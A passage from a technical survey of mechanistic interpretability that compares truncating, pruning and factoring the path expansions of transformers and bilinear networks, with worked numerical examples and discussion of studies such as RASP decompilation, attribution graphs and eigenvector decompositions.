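Dong and colleagues give a reason to expect long paths through attention layers to matter less. Attention replaces each position's vector with a weighted average, and repeated averaging makes the vectors at different positions more alike. Let r measure how much they differ. The attention scores multiply a query by a key, so differences between positions affect the pattern by an amount proportional to r². The pattern acts on value vectors that differ by an amount proportional to r, so after one layer without a skip connection,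 the remaining difference is at most a constant times r³. If the constant is 1 and r starts at 0.5, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two, and about 7 × 10⁻⁹ after three. The exponent is three for the same reason that expanding the attention scores roughly cubes the number of terms.

The proof guarantees this collapse only if the weights and the initial differences are small enough, but Dong and colleagues also observed it in three older language models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet. When they removed the skip connections, the vectors at different positions quickly became nearly identical. Skip connections prevent this because at least the direct path keeps the original differences.

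This result supports truncation less than it may seem to. A collapsed term is the same at every position, but it need not be small, so dropping it could still shift the output. The very fast rate of collapse also depends on each layer receiving vectors that are already alike. In a network with skip connections, a layer computes its attention pattern from the whole residual stream, which has not collapsed. Repeated averaging along a long path should still remove differences between positions, but the proof does not show that this happens as fast.

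Dong and colleagues also tested paths directly. They trained small six-layer attention networks on three tasks: memorising random labels for the tokens in 500 sentences, sorting eight letters, and finding which of ten points lie on the outer boundary of the set. They then made predictions using only random samples of paths of a given length. Paths through one head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while longer paths did little better than guessing. The direct path, which moves no information between positions, was useless.

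Dong and colleagues conclude that the network relies almost entirely on short paths. But a term that corrects a lower-order term can look useless when tested alone. Sampling may also bias the result towards short paths. A network with six layers of two heads has 12 paths of order 1 and 240 of order 4, so a sample of the same size covers a much smaller share of the order-4 paths. Running the algorithm of Elhage and colleagues on the same networks would be more informative, because it adds all the terms of each order to the lower-order terms.

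### Taylor approximations of full transformers

Before truncating a full transformer, a researcher has to deal with the layers that do not multiply out. Chen and colleagues do this with jets, their generalisation of truncated Taylor series. When a layer applies a nonlinear function to the sum of two earlier contributions, they approximate the function with one polynomial around the first contribution and another around the second. They then evaluate both polynomials at the full sum and take a weighted average.

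For example, let f(x) = x² and let the contributions be 1 and 2, so the true value is f(1 + 2) = 9. The degree-0 polynomials are the constants f(1) = 1 and f(2) = 4, which average 2.5. The degree-1 polynomials are the tangent lines at 1 and 2, which give 5 and 8 at x = 3 and average 6.5. At degree 2 both polynomials are exact, whereas in a transformer some error generally remains at every degree. The error also depends on the weights. Giving all the weight to the second tangent line would reduce the error from 2.5 to 1. Chen and colleagues can choose the weights separately for each input to minimize the error.

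Chen and colleagues compared some of these expansions with the logits of several GPT models on 100 sentences. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, was high and often close to 1. In an example from GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, the expansion and the model agreed on the most likely next token at every position. These results are encouraging, but cosine similarity ignores differences in length. More importantly, one kind of expansion they tested has a term for each block, and the other starts from the residual stream at a chosen layer, which already contains everything the earlier layers computed. Neither splits the network into 2^L paths and keeps the short ones, so a good match says little about whether low-order paths are enough. Chen and colleagues describe the method as a way to rewrite a network, not to approximate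 it in any strict sense, and leave the size of the error as an empirical question.

Chen and colleagues do examine some low-order paths separately. Paths with no attention and at most one MLP layer give a table of which token tends to follow which, and paths through one attention head give tables involving three tokens. In OLMo-7B, an open language model, one head's table contained phrases like "for use purposes", and another's contained pieces of dates. To check whether a component did what its table suggested, they removed it and measured the change in the relevant logits. The logits fell in every case, but by very different amounts. Removing one MLP layer in Meta's Llama 2 lowered the logits for the endings "-ing" and "-ity" by about 10 and 12. For the four attention heads they list, the drop ranged from 0.0001 to 0.157. A change of 0.0001 is hardly evidence that the head does what its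 table suggests. Chen and colleagues think that other components may do the same job, and note that their three-token paths leave out the MLP layers.

Low-order tables can also miss a change that depends on context. Chen and colleagues compared Llama 2 with its chat version, which Meta had trained further using human feedback. On one test of toxic language, the score fell from 21.25 to 0. But the share of probability on toxic word pairs in the two-token tables only fell from 0.03445 to 0.03377. They conclude that the extra training hid the toxic knowledge without removing it. Some of their other results support this. For example, with the most provocative prompts, the chat model produced toxic text 84% of the time, compared with 88% for the original. But the two-token paths leave out attention, so the tables would look much the same if the extra training had mainly changed how the model uses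 context.

### Cutting a polynomial by degree

In a polynomial network, one can drop terms above a chosen degree instead of a chosen order. This is convenient to compute because multiplying two monomials adds their degrees, so a monomial above the cutoff can never contribute to one that is kept. A program can therefore discard the high-degree monomials after every layer and still get exact coefficients for the rest. In the NN2Poly example of Morala and colleagues, where the polynomial has degree 81, a cutoff at degree 2 would leave only 66 monomials for ten input variables.

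The size of the error then depends on the inputs. The two-layer network from the previous section computes x + 2x² + 2x³ + x⁴, and a cutoff at degree 2 leaves x + 2x²:

| x | Full polynomial | Up to degree 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1221 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 42 | 10 |

The truncation error also depends on where the inputs are measured from. Cutting x² at degree 1 leaves nothing, so the approximation at x = 10.1 is 0. But if we write x as 10 + u, x² becomes 100 + 20u + u², and cutting that at degree 1 gives 102 at the same point, close to the true value of 102.01. Which terms are low-degree therefore depends partly on how we describe the inputs. Anyone who truncates a polynomial network should check the error on real data, including unusual examples with large values.

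Polynomial additive models avoid this error by fixing the highest degree before training, so there are no terms to drop afterwards. However, they can't represent interactions above that degree, and they don't explain an existing network. Even with a low degree, the list of terms can still be long, as the count for 784 pixels showed.

### An attempt on "is" and "was"

The most direct attempt to explain a language model's behaviour order by order seems to be unpublished. Shlegeris and Greenblatt discuss it in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. Greenblatt did the work around 2022 at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He wanted to know how models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was" as the next word. This choice accounts for a relatively large part of such a model's loss, and he did not pick it for being easy to explain.

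Greenblatt split the model's prediction into first-order terms, which describe how individual words affect it, then second-order terms, third-order terms and so on. "Order" here seems to mean how many words a term combines, so it is closer to degree than to the number of heads on a path. He used custom polynomial language models for some of this work because they were easier to split up. He also read a lot of web text and plotted many of the second- and third-order terms.

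Greenblatt found many small rules. The first-order terms roughly added up evidence from individual words, a second-order term subtracted a correction, and third-order terms adjusted the result again. Capital letters changed how much attention some words received, and the MLP layers added effects of their own. He remembers it as "a huge mess", with no obvious way to reproduce the model's statistics short of training another model. If the corrections were as important as he describes, keeping only the first-order terms would have given the wrong strengths even for the words they covered.

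The higher orders were also hard to compute. By the fifth, the expressions involved such large chains of matrix multiplications that Redwood had to write special code to make them practical to compute. Greenblatt says that he got "moderately far", but he now doubts that this way of splitting up a model suits how models work. He was recalling unpublished work on small models and gave no error figures, so we can't tell from his account how much of the choice between "is" and "was" each order explained. Besides using a cutoff, Greenblatt looked within each order for terms that he could simplify or set to zero.

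## Pruning: keeping only the terms that seem to matter

Pruning drops terms that contribute little, whatever their order, whereas truncation drops every term above a chosen order. The most direct way to prune is to compute every term, sort them by size and keep the largest. At a million terms per second, a computer would need about nine months to go through the 2.3 × 10¹³ paths of the model with twelve layers of twelve heads, and it would have to start again for each new text. No computer could finish the list for an attention-only model of GPT-3's shape.

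Judging terms one at a time can mislead even when the list is short. *Dissecting the Interplay of Attention Paths in a Statistical Mechanics Theory* tested a network with only four paths on telling apart two kinds of random sequence. One path, designed to suit the task, reached about 94% accuracy alone. The other three did no better than chance alone, so a ranking by individual accuracy would have treated them the same. But when combined with the good path, one of the three made the network more robust to noise, while the other two made it worse.

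### Cutting connections before expanding

Researchers usually get around the listing problem by removing parts of the network first and multiplying out only what remains. Because the number of paths grows exponentially, removing heads reduces it sharply. If we keep 12 of the 144 heads in the twelve-layer model, or about 8%, at most 4,096 paths remain, which is about one in 5.7 billion of the original paths.

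We can also remove single connections, such as the one that carries a first-layer head's output to the query of a second-layer head. The number of connections grows only with the square of the number of layers. Removing a connection tests all the terms that pass through it at once, so we will see an effect if thousands of tiny terms add up to something important.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, built a full method on this idea. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. In their version, "select" computes attention scores, "aggregate" uses the scores to average information from earlier positions, an elementwise operation performs the computation of an MLP layer, and "project" produces logits. If layer normalisation can be replaced with a linear operation, any transformer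 with GPT-2's architecture can be translated exactly into such a program.

The translation gives each path its own variable, and each head needs a line for every pair of variables that its query and key can compare. For a model with four heads per layer, the full program has 56 lines with one layer and 16,201,616 with four. More than 99% of the lines in the four-layer program compute attention scores. These counts assume that each MLP layer is split into separate functions of its inputs, which is only an approximation. Without the split, Huang and colleagues' formula gives 331,700 lines for the four-layer model and about 1.7 × 10²⁶ for the smallest GPT-2, which has twelve layers of twelve heads.

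(The number of lines grows more slowly than the number of terms in the earlier expansion of attention scores, which roughly cubed at each layer. The program keeps softmax, so it adds up a head's scores before using them, and they don't multiply out with the values.)

Huang and colleagues never write out the full program. They prune in three stages:

1. They start with the connections between whole parts of the network. The four-layer model has 532 of these, and each carries every path that uses it.
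2. They expand the surviving connections into separate paths and prune those.
3. They multiply out the attention scores of the surviving heads, pairing each remaining query input with each remaining key input, and prune the products.

In the full program, a fourth-layer head has 2,000 possible inputs to its query and 2,000 to its key, which makes four million products. If pruning keeps three inputs on each side, the third stage has only nine products to test.

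At each stage, every remaining item gets a gate, and the method trains all the gates together. Training penalizes both the difference between the pruned model's predictions and the original's, and the number of open gates. In the first two stages, closing a gate replaces the signal with a learned constant vector. Raising the penalty on open gates gives a shorter program that usually matches the original model less well. Huang and colleagues take the shortest program that agrees with the model on at least 90% of inputs. This standard is fairly strict, because agreeing on an input means agreeing at every position that counted in training.

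### What the short programs look like

The models were small, with one to four layers, up to four heads per layer and a residual stream of 16 to 256 numbers. Each learned a single task, such as sorting numbers, copying a list or recognising a simple formal language. For finding the most frequent character in a string, the one-layer and four-layer models shrank to equivalent three-line programs. The first line computes each character's frequency, the second turns the frequencies into logits, and the third applies softmax.

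Other programs were nearly as short. A model trained to copy a list without repeats used an induction head. A model trained to sort numbers looked for the smallest number larger than the one it had just written. On average, the programs agreed with their models on 93% of inputs after the first two stages and 95% after the third. Agreement probably rose because each stage also relearns some of the constants.

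The method worked best on models that could handle longer inputs than they were trained on. Huang and colleagues trained the models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The method succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks for which some model passed this test, and on 9 of the 14 formal languages. It failed on all six tasks for which no model passed. Huang and colleagues attribute these failures to the models, which they think rely on tangled mechanisms instead of short programs.

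The programs may have failed only because they had to reproduce the models' erratic behaviour on long inputs. To check this, Huang and colleagues pruned six models that were nearly perfect on short inputs and unreliable on long ones, using only short inputs. Three could now be reduced to a program, but the other three could not. So at least some models do a task almost perfectly in a way that this method can't shorten.

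The method failed for a different reason on the five formal languages whose models performed well on long inputs. Those models depended on the nonlinear part of layer normalisation, which the method removes. One of them had learned to recognise brackets nested up to three deep, although the method worked for depths of two, four and twelve. Failure on a task therefore doesn't mean that the task has no short program.

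A short program can also contain large tables. Huang and colleagues try to replace each table with a simple named rule, such as "the key equals the query". This worked for 34% of the select operations, 30% of the project operations and 19% of the MLP operations. A person has to inspect the rest, usually as heat maps. The sorting task has 150 different numbers, so its table of attention scores has at least 22,500 entries. This table has a clear pattern, in which the numbers just above the current one get the highest scores, but pruning doesn't guarantee that a table will have a clear pattern.

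Huang and colleagues don't expect a whole language model to become a short program, because its training data are too varied. They suggest that language models may contain short programs for particular tasks, and leave this for future work.

### Pruning heads and circuits in other small networks

"Dissecting the Interplay of Attention Paths" instead scores the paths using a theory of how a simplified attention network learns to combine them. The theory gives each pair of paths a weight. A head's score is the sum of the sizes of the weights for all pairs of paths that run through it.

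The researchers tested the scores on a network with two layers of four heads each, trained to pick which of two labelled images matched a third. Removing the two lowest-scoring heads, which held 25% of the parameters, reduced accuracy only slightly, even without retraining. Accuracy improved on pictures of clothing, which the network had not been trained on. A larger network with eight heads per layer could also lose 25% of its parameters.

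These results support the theory, but the method, like a direct ranking, would have too many terms to list in a larger network. The small network has 16 paths and 256 pairs of paths. A network with twelve layers of twelve heads would have about 8 × 10²⁵ pairs, and skip connections would add more. The theory leaves out skip connections and MLP layers, and it assumes that every attention pattern depends directly on the original input.

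Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, pruned a network that includes MLP layers. In-context learning means picking up a rule from the input without any change to the weights. Their transformer had two layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers. It had to predict the next state in a sequence, where there were ten possible states and the current state set the odds for the next one. The odds for each sequence came from one of a fixed set of tables.

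The network used one of four strategies, depending on the number of tables and the length of training. It either memorised the tables and worked out which one applied, or estimated the odds directly from the sequence. Either way, it could use the frequencies of single states or of neighbouring pairs. To find the circuit behind each strategy, Gibson and colleagues recorded what passed along each connection, replaced one connection at a time with its average, and measured the change in the predictions. They found four sparse circuits. After "minor alterations", models restricted to these circuits retained "much of their performance". We should expect some alteration, because testing connections one at a time doesn't measure the effect of removing many together.

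Gibson and colleagues also studied a simplified attention-only version whose prediction is the sum of four path terms. When this version learns to estimate the odds from neighbouring pairs, the final solution needs only the term that passes through the second layer alone. The term that passes through the first layer alone does not contribute to that solution, but early in training it did the most to make the first layer attend to the previous state, and the final solution depends on that attention. Pruning the finished network would therefore remove a term that helps explain how the network learned.

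### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues use pruned attribution graphs to study much larger models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, one prompt at a time. They train a substitute for the MLP layers, made of features that each ideally respond to one recognisable thing, such as the word "digital". The largest substitute for Haiku had 30 million features, but only around a hundred were active at each token position.

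The graph's nodes are the active features, the input tokens and the possible output tokens. An edge shows how much one node directly adds to another. If a feature has an activity of 2 and its connection to a later feature has a weight of 0.3, the edge is 0.6. Freezing the attention patterns and normalisation makes the direct effects between features linear, so the total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges. Each edge combines all the routes between two features that run only through attention heads and the residual stream. Routes through other features appear as chains of edges.

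Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges and far more chains. To decide which nodes matter, we need the total influence of each one on the output along all the chains, and a single matrix calculation can provide it. Suppose a graph has an input x, two features f and g, and an output y, with these edges:

| From | To | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| x | f | 0.5 |
| x | g | 0.2 |
| f | g | 0.4 |
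| f | y | 0.3 |
| g | y | 0.5 |

The influence along a chain is the product of its weights. Three chains lead from x to y. The chain through f alone gives 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, the chain through g alone gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, and the chain through both gives 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10. The total influence of x on y is 0.35.

Now put the weights in a square matrix A, with one row and one column per node. Multiplying A by itself adds up all the two-step chains between each pair of nodes, A³ adds up the three-step chains, and so on. The total influence is

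A + A² + A³ + … = (1 − A)⁻¹ − 1

where 1 stands for the identity matrix. This is the matrix version of the formula for a geometric series. The sum stops after a finite number of steps because the edges only run forwards. For x and y, A² contains 0.25 and A³ contains 0.10, which again gives 0.35. The inverse takes about as many steps as the cube of the number of nodes, while the number of chains can grow exponentially. If edges of opposite sign might hide each other's influence, we can use their absolute values for the ranking.

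Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes and edges with the most direct or indirect influence on the output. With their default settings, the pruned graph typically has a tenth of the nodes and explains only 20% less of the behaviour. But it often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. To make the simple diagrams in the paper, researchers also group related features by hand. No automatic method they tried could produce all the groupings they needed.

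The graphs also contain error nodes, which hold the difference between the outputs of the real MLP layers and those of the substitute. Without these corrections, the best substitute for a smaller, 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The test left out the easiest cases, since it used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so any influence that leads back to one remains unexplained.

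Ameisen and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about 25% of prompts, so their method suits exploration better than routine checking. Kamath and colleagues later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. Neuronpedia, an interpretability website, describes replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind.

A graph covers only one prompt. When Ameisen and colleagues looked for connections that hold across all prompts, ranking them by weight gave poor results. Millions of features share the residual stream, so two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. For a feature that predicts the names of games, many of the strongest connections had no clear relation to games. Multiplying each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together removed many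 of the unrelated connections. But it also ranked some extremely small weights highly, so the ranking depended heavily on the choice of measure.

### Small terms, cancelling terms and shared parts

Suppose one term adds 5 to a logit and 10,000 other terms add 0.001 each. The small terms contribute 10 in total, twice as much as the large one. Pruning every term below 0.01 would keep only the large term and discard two thirds of the sum.

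Testing terms in groups reveals this problem but doesn't solve it. A connection that carries all 10,000 small terms would survive the first stage of Huang and colleagues' method because cutting it would have a large effect. Once the method expands the connection into paths, no single path has enough effect to survive a high penalty, and losing them all makes the match with the model worse. A low penalty keeps every path, which leaves the program too long to read. The method would then fail to find a short program, which is better than finding a wrong one. This may be why it could not shorten some of the networks.

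Large terms can also cancel. If one term adds 100 and another adds −99, together they contribute only 1, less than a single term of 5. Ranking terms by size still puts both near the top, and a cutoff that keeps the first but drops the second causes an error of 99. Removing both causes an error of only 1. But if they cancel only on ordinary text, removing them could cause large errors on unusual text that wasn't used to decide which terms to prune.

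Backup parts cause the opposite problem. Say a network answers correctly whenever a score is above 1, and two heads each add 2 to the score. Removing either head leaves the answer correct, so each looks useless when tested alone. Removing both leaves a score of 0 and a wrong answer.

Paths also share parts, so the effect of removing several parts together isn't the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. Suppose the residual stream is a single number that starts at 1, and each of two layers adds half of what it receives. The expansion is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 2.25. Removing either layer lowers the output by 0.75, because it removes that layer's own 0.5 term and the 0.25 term that passes through both layers. Removing both lowers the output by 1.25, not 1.5, because the shared 0.25 term is only lost once.

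Training all the gates together, as Huang and colleagues do, helps with backup and shared parts because the method measures the effect of many removals at once. But it is not guaranteed to find the best combination, because 532 connections give 2⁵³² (about 10¹⁶⁰) possible sets to keep, and training explores very few of them.

### What replaces a removed part

The result of pruning also depends on what replaces the removed part. Suppose a head adds 5 to a logit on half of all texts and 7 on the other half. If we replace its output with 0, the logit changes by 5 or 7 and the head looks important. If we replace it with its average, 6, the logit changes by only 1. Using the average measures only how much the head's variation across texts matters, not everything the head adds.

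Replacing a head's output with its average can give later layers a value they never received in training. For example, if a head adds either −1 or 1 equally often, its average is 0, which it never actually adds. The later layers' response to 0 may be poor evidence of what the head normally does.

The studies differ in what they substitute for the removed parts. Elhage and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with zeros when they measured the orders of their two-layer model. Gibson and colleagues used averages. Huang and colleagues used constants that make the pruned model match the original as closely as possible, so a part is removed if some constant can replace it. This leads to shorter programs, but the constants can also reproduce some of the removed parts' effects, so a program's biases may contain the average effect of many deleted terms.

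### Brackets and misleading weights

A pruned network can still mislead someone who examines its parts separately. Wen, Liu and colleagues studied this problem in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023), using Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets, such as "[()]" but not "([)]". A person would work out which closing bracket can come next by finding the last opening bracket that has no partner. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that seemed to do the same.

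Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers that reached at least 97% accuracy, but their attention patterns usually didn't look like this. They also proved that such a pattern isn't necessary. In a simplified two-layer transformer, perfect prediction at every length requires mainly that the contributions of each matched pair of brackets cancel, so that the pair has no effect on later predictions. Many attention patterns meet this condition, including one that gives every position the same weight. The network solves the task partly through this cancellation, so pruning one bracket's contribution without the other's would break the solution.

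Another of their theorems shows that one can approximate any transformer by pruning a larger transformer whose weights are random. The remaining weights keep their random values, and the network's behaviour depends on which weights remain and how they combine. Examining one head or matrix at a time can therefore give the wrong idea of what the network does.

More generally, if a large random network contains a subnetwork for almost any task, as the theorem suggests, a search that freely removes parts could construct an algorithm that the original network never used.

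Defenders of pruning can reply that Wen and colleagues criticize methods that examine single components, and say their criticism doesn't contradict work on whole circuits. Huang and colleagues' programs cover the whole computation. For one type of bracket nested up to four deep, their method produced a four-line program that gives every position the same attention weight. That pattern alone reveals nothing about brackets, but the whole program is clear. It measures the shares of opening and closing brackets so far, and an MLP operation uses them to decide what may come next. Counting wouldn't be enough with several types of bracket, so this example is easier than the ones Wen and colleagues studied.

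A second reply is that the pruned network has to reproduce the original model's answers. A subnetwork that does the task would fail this test if it came from a random network, because the random network doesn't do the task. But the test is weaker for a trained model that is nearly always right, since any correct algorithm would agree with it most of the time. The inputs that the model gets wrong are more informative.

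Repeated runs give some further support. For 17 of 21 models, every pruning run that passed the 90% mark gave a connection graph that either contained the published one or was part of it. Huang and colleagues also trained ten models from different random weights to find the most frequent character. Pruning them gave seven different graphs but only one program. This makes it less likely that the results are artifacts of the search, although a task this simple may have only one short program.

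A better test is to change something inside the network and see whether the pruned account predicts the result. Gibson and colleagues did this with the circuit that memorises tables of odds. In their account, the second attention layer averages information about neighbouring pairs, and the last MLP layer uses the average to identify which table applies. They took this average from a sequence that followed one table and inserted it while the network was processing a sequence that followed another. The network's predictions then followed the first table, as the account implies.

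Ameisen and colleagues ran similar tests on their graphs, with mostly consistent results. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one group of features handles the last digit and others handle the approximate size of the answer. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. Suppressing the features for the final 9 should then have given 92, as if the model had added 6 and 6, but it answered 91. Attention patterns were frozen in these tests, so effects that normally run through them would not have shown up.

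## Keeping the sum in factored form

Truncation and pruning both discard terms. The third response keeps every term but doesn't multiply out the product, just as one can use (a + b)(c + d) without expanding it to ac + ad + bc + bd. A network already computes in this factored form, because the residual stream adds up everything that reaches a layer before the layer uses it. In the model with twelve layers of twelve heads, each head therefore runs once, although it lies on 1.8 trillion paths.

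### Many terms, few steps

The determinant, a number calculated from a square table, shows how large the saving can be. Its definition is a sum of products, each of which takes one entry from every row and every column, and half of the products get a minus sign. A table with n rows has n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 of them. For the rows (2, 1, 1), (4, 3, 3) and (8, 7, 9), the six products give

54 + 24 + 28 − 24 − 36 − 42 = 4

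A shorter method uses the fact that subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves the determinant unchanged. Subtracting 2 times the first row from the second and 4 times the first row from the third leaves (0, 1, 1) and (0, 3, 5). Subtracting 3 times the new second row from the new third row then leaves (0, 0, 2). Every entry below the diagonal is now zero, so the only product left is 2 × 1 × 2 = 4.

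With 20 rows, the definition has 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products, and a computer that handled a million per second would need about 77,000 years. Row subtraction takes about 2,700 multiplications and divisions, and the number of steps grows as n³. It takes fewer steps because each subtraction produces numbers that all the later steps use, whereas the full sum repeatedly recalculates the same partial products.

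Not every long sum has such a shortcut. The permanent has the same n! products, all with plus signs, and every known exact method for it takes exponentially many steps. So we can't judge how hard a function is to compute from the number of terms alone.

Neural networks come with a short factored form because people designed them to run quickly. But this form is the network itself, which is what we wanted to explain. It becomes useful when it lets us answer a question about the expansion without writing it out. For example, the stack of ten layers that each compute x + x² has an expansion with about 3 × 10²⁰⁸ terms. We can count them by setting x to 1. Every term then equals 1, so the output is the number of terms, and computing it takes ten multiplications and ten additions.

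### The number of terms depends on the coordinates

Consider the fourth power of one linear function of 100 variables:

(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₁₀₀x₁₀₀)⁴

Multiplying out the fourth power of a linear function of 100 variables gives 4,421,275 monomials if none of the coefficients is zero. If we instead use the linear function as one of 100 new coordinates and call it s, its fourth power is a single term, s⁴.

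A change of coordinates that shortens one function's expansion can lengthen another's. For example, the single monomial x₁⁴ becomes 4,421,275 monomials in coordinates where x₁ is a mixture of all 100 new variables.

Whether two variables interact depends on the choice of coordinates. With s = x₁ + x₂ and t = x₁ − x₂, the product x₁x₂ equals (s² − t²)/4. So x₁ and x₂ interact in this function, while s and t contribute separately.

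So it makes little sense to call any term *the* unit of explanation without a reason for choosing the coordinates. We often have a reason to choose the input coordinates, since people can point to a pixel or a token. Once we fix those coordinates, the list of monomials is unique. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues rely on a theorem that each polynomial has exactly one symmetric table of coefficients, whatever weights produced the polynomial.

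We have much more freedom to choose the variables inside the network. We can multiply the output of one bilinear layer by any invertible matrix and build the inverse into the next layer. The network still computes the same function, but the terms written in the variables between the two layers change.

For most functions, no choice of coordinates makes the list short. A fourth power of a linear function of 100 variables has only 100 adjustable coefficients, while a general homogeneous polynomial of degree 4 in those variables has 4,421,275. Writing a typical one as a sum of fourth powers therefore takes at least 44,213 of them. If a trained network does have a short list in some coordinates, we have learned something about that network.

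### One bilinear layer as a sum of squares

For a single bilinear layer, linear algebra provides good coordinates. Pearce and colleagues pick an output, such as the score for the digit 5, write its interaction matrix in symmetric form, and find the eigenvectors, the directions that the matrix only stretches or flips. The eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix scales each one. A symmetric matrix always has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, and using them as coordinates removes all the products of two different variables.

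The earlier example, 3x₁² + 5x₁x₂ − 2x₂², has the symmetric matrix with rows (3, 2.5) and (2.5, −2). Its eigenvalues are about 4.04 and −3.04, and the function becomes

4.04 (0.92x₁ + 0.38x₂)² − 3.04 (0.92x₂ − 0.38x₁)²

At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the unrounded squares contribute 20.08 and −0.08, which add up to 20 as before. Here the change shortens the list from three terms to two, but with 512 variables it replaces up to 131,328 monomials with at most 512 squares. If most eigenvalues are close to zero, a few squares approximate the sum well, and keeping those with the largest eigenvalues gives the best approximation of the matrix for that number of squares.

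The squares are not unique either. The same function also equals

¼ (4x₁ + x₂)² − ¼ (2x₁ − 3x₂)²

which is just as exact and uses different directions. The eigenvectors stand out only because they are perpendicular, and that depends on the scale we use for each input. Any such form needs at least one positive and one negative square, but the patterns inside the squares are partly a matter of choice.

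Pearce and colleagues first tried the method on small image classifiers with one bilinear layer. For handwritten digits, only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large, and keeping just a handful of eigenvectors reduced accuracy by only 0.01%. Many of the eigenvectors were interpretable when drawn as images. For the digit 5, the two largest positive ones respond to the horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom part. The negative ones mostly respond to strokes that would make the digit something other than a 5. When the researchers retrained the model, the leading eigenvectors were similar, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

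The negative squares can determine the answer. On one badly drawn 5, the positive eigenvectors gave about equal support to 5, 6 and 8. The model classified it correctly because the negative eigenvectors suppressed 5 the least. An explanation that showed only the best-matching pattern for each digit would have left this out.

Since the eigenvectors come from the weights alone, they can expose problems that ordinary test images don't. In a model trained without added noise, some eigenvectors relied on pixels at the edge of the image, which are active in fewer than 1% of images. Pearce and colleagues used this to build masks that changed only those pixels, each targeting one digit. Adding a mask made the model mistake other digits for the target more often than adding a randomly shuffled mask did, which is good evidence that the model uses these patterns.

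They also tried a public challenge to work out how a classifier labels its images. The hidden rule depended on whether an image resembled one particular "1" or its photographic negative. The method could not analyse the original network, so they trained a bilinear one on the same task. The new network had a single large eigenvalue, and its eigenvector showed the target image. The task suits the method unusually well, because squaring gives the same result for a pattern and its negative.

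### Eigenvectors in language models

The choice of which output to decompose is less obvious in a deep language model. Pearce and colleagues took their output directions from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to split a model's internal vectors into features. In a six-layer model trained on simple children's stories, one feature is active after words like "not" and "never" and raises the logits of positive words such as "good".

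Two of its eigenvalues stand out, at 0.62 and −0.66. When an input makes negative words such as "bad" more likely, it affects both squares about equally, so their contributions cancel. When a negation is also present, the positive square becomes much larger and the feature turns on. The layer therefore computes something close to "negative word expected AND negation present". The two squares predict the feature's activity with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 on inputs where the feature is active. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example.

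They also tested many features in three language models with up to 335 million parameters. Using one eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 with a feature's activity, and using two gave more than 0.75 for most features. These figures cover only inputs on which the feature was active, and the match was generally worse on other inputs. A correlation of 0.75 accounts for only 56% of the variation, which is enough to suggest what a feature responds to but much weaker than the result for digits.

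The result also depended on the autoencoder. Training it 16 times as long raised the average correlation with two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The language model was the same throughout. Whether its layer looked simple depended mostly on which output directions the researchers examined.

Pearce and colleagues point out that an eigenvector need not correspond to a single concept. When many eigenvalues are large, the eigenvectors may be harder to interpret because they must be perpendicular, while a model need not store its concepts in perpendicular directions.

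### Several layers at once

When bilinear layers are stacked, one matrix can no longer hold the coefficients. Three layers give a polynomial of degree 8, so the table of coefficients for one output needs eight input indices.

A tensor is a table with any number of indices, and a tensor network is a large tensor written as smaller ones joined together. The stack above is a tree-shaped tensor network in which the last layer appears once, the middle layer twice and the first layer four times, because each layer uses two copies of the one below. All copies of a layer are identical, so a calculation done for one copy applies to the rest.

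A simple case shows how to calculate with a table without building it. The table for (a₁x₁ + … + a₁₀₀x₁₀₀)⁴ has 100⁴ = 100 million entries, and so does the table for a second linear function with coefficients b₁ to b₁₀₀. To compare the two tables, we might want to multiply all the matching entries and add the results. The answer is exactly

(a₁b₁ + … + a₁₀₀b₁₀₀)⁴

which takes about 100 multiplications. In a tree of bilinear layers, a similar calculation works one layer at a time, with each layer using the result from the layer before.

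*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* uses this to find good coordinates for every layer of a χ-net in three steps:

1. Starting at the input, rewrite each layer so that its output directions are perpendicular and equally scaled. Move whatever is left over into the next layer, so that the whole function stays the same.
2. Starting at the output, calculate how much each direction between two layers contributes to the size of the full table, measured by the sum of its squared entries. Use the eigenvectors of this calculation as the new coordinates.
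3. Drop the directions that contribute least.

The first two steps are exact, and only the third is an approximation. In a three-layer χ-net trained on photographs of house numbers, removing about 70% of the directions did not reduce accuracy, and removing 90% reduced it slightly. The method also found structure that can't be seen by examining each layer separately. A standard decomposition of each layer alone suggested between 83 and 229 important directions at each connection, but this method, which considers the whole network, reduced that to between 2 and 13.

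The first two layers were also almost linear. About 90% of the size of their interaction matrices came from products with the constant input, which leave the degree unchanged. The researchers could therefore trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the image, where they looked like typical digits. The last layer was denser and combined many patterns.

χ-nets with one to four layers scored 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points lower than ReLU networks, although the abstract describes their accuracy as equal to that of a standard network. With three layers, the χ-net scored 85.4% and the ReLU network 87.3%. That loss of accuracy may be acceptable for a network that is easier to analyse.

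### Where the difficulty returns

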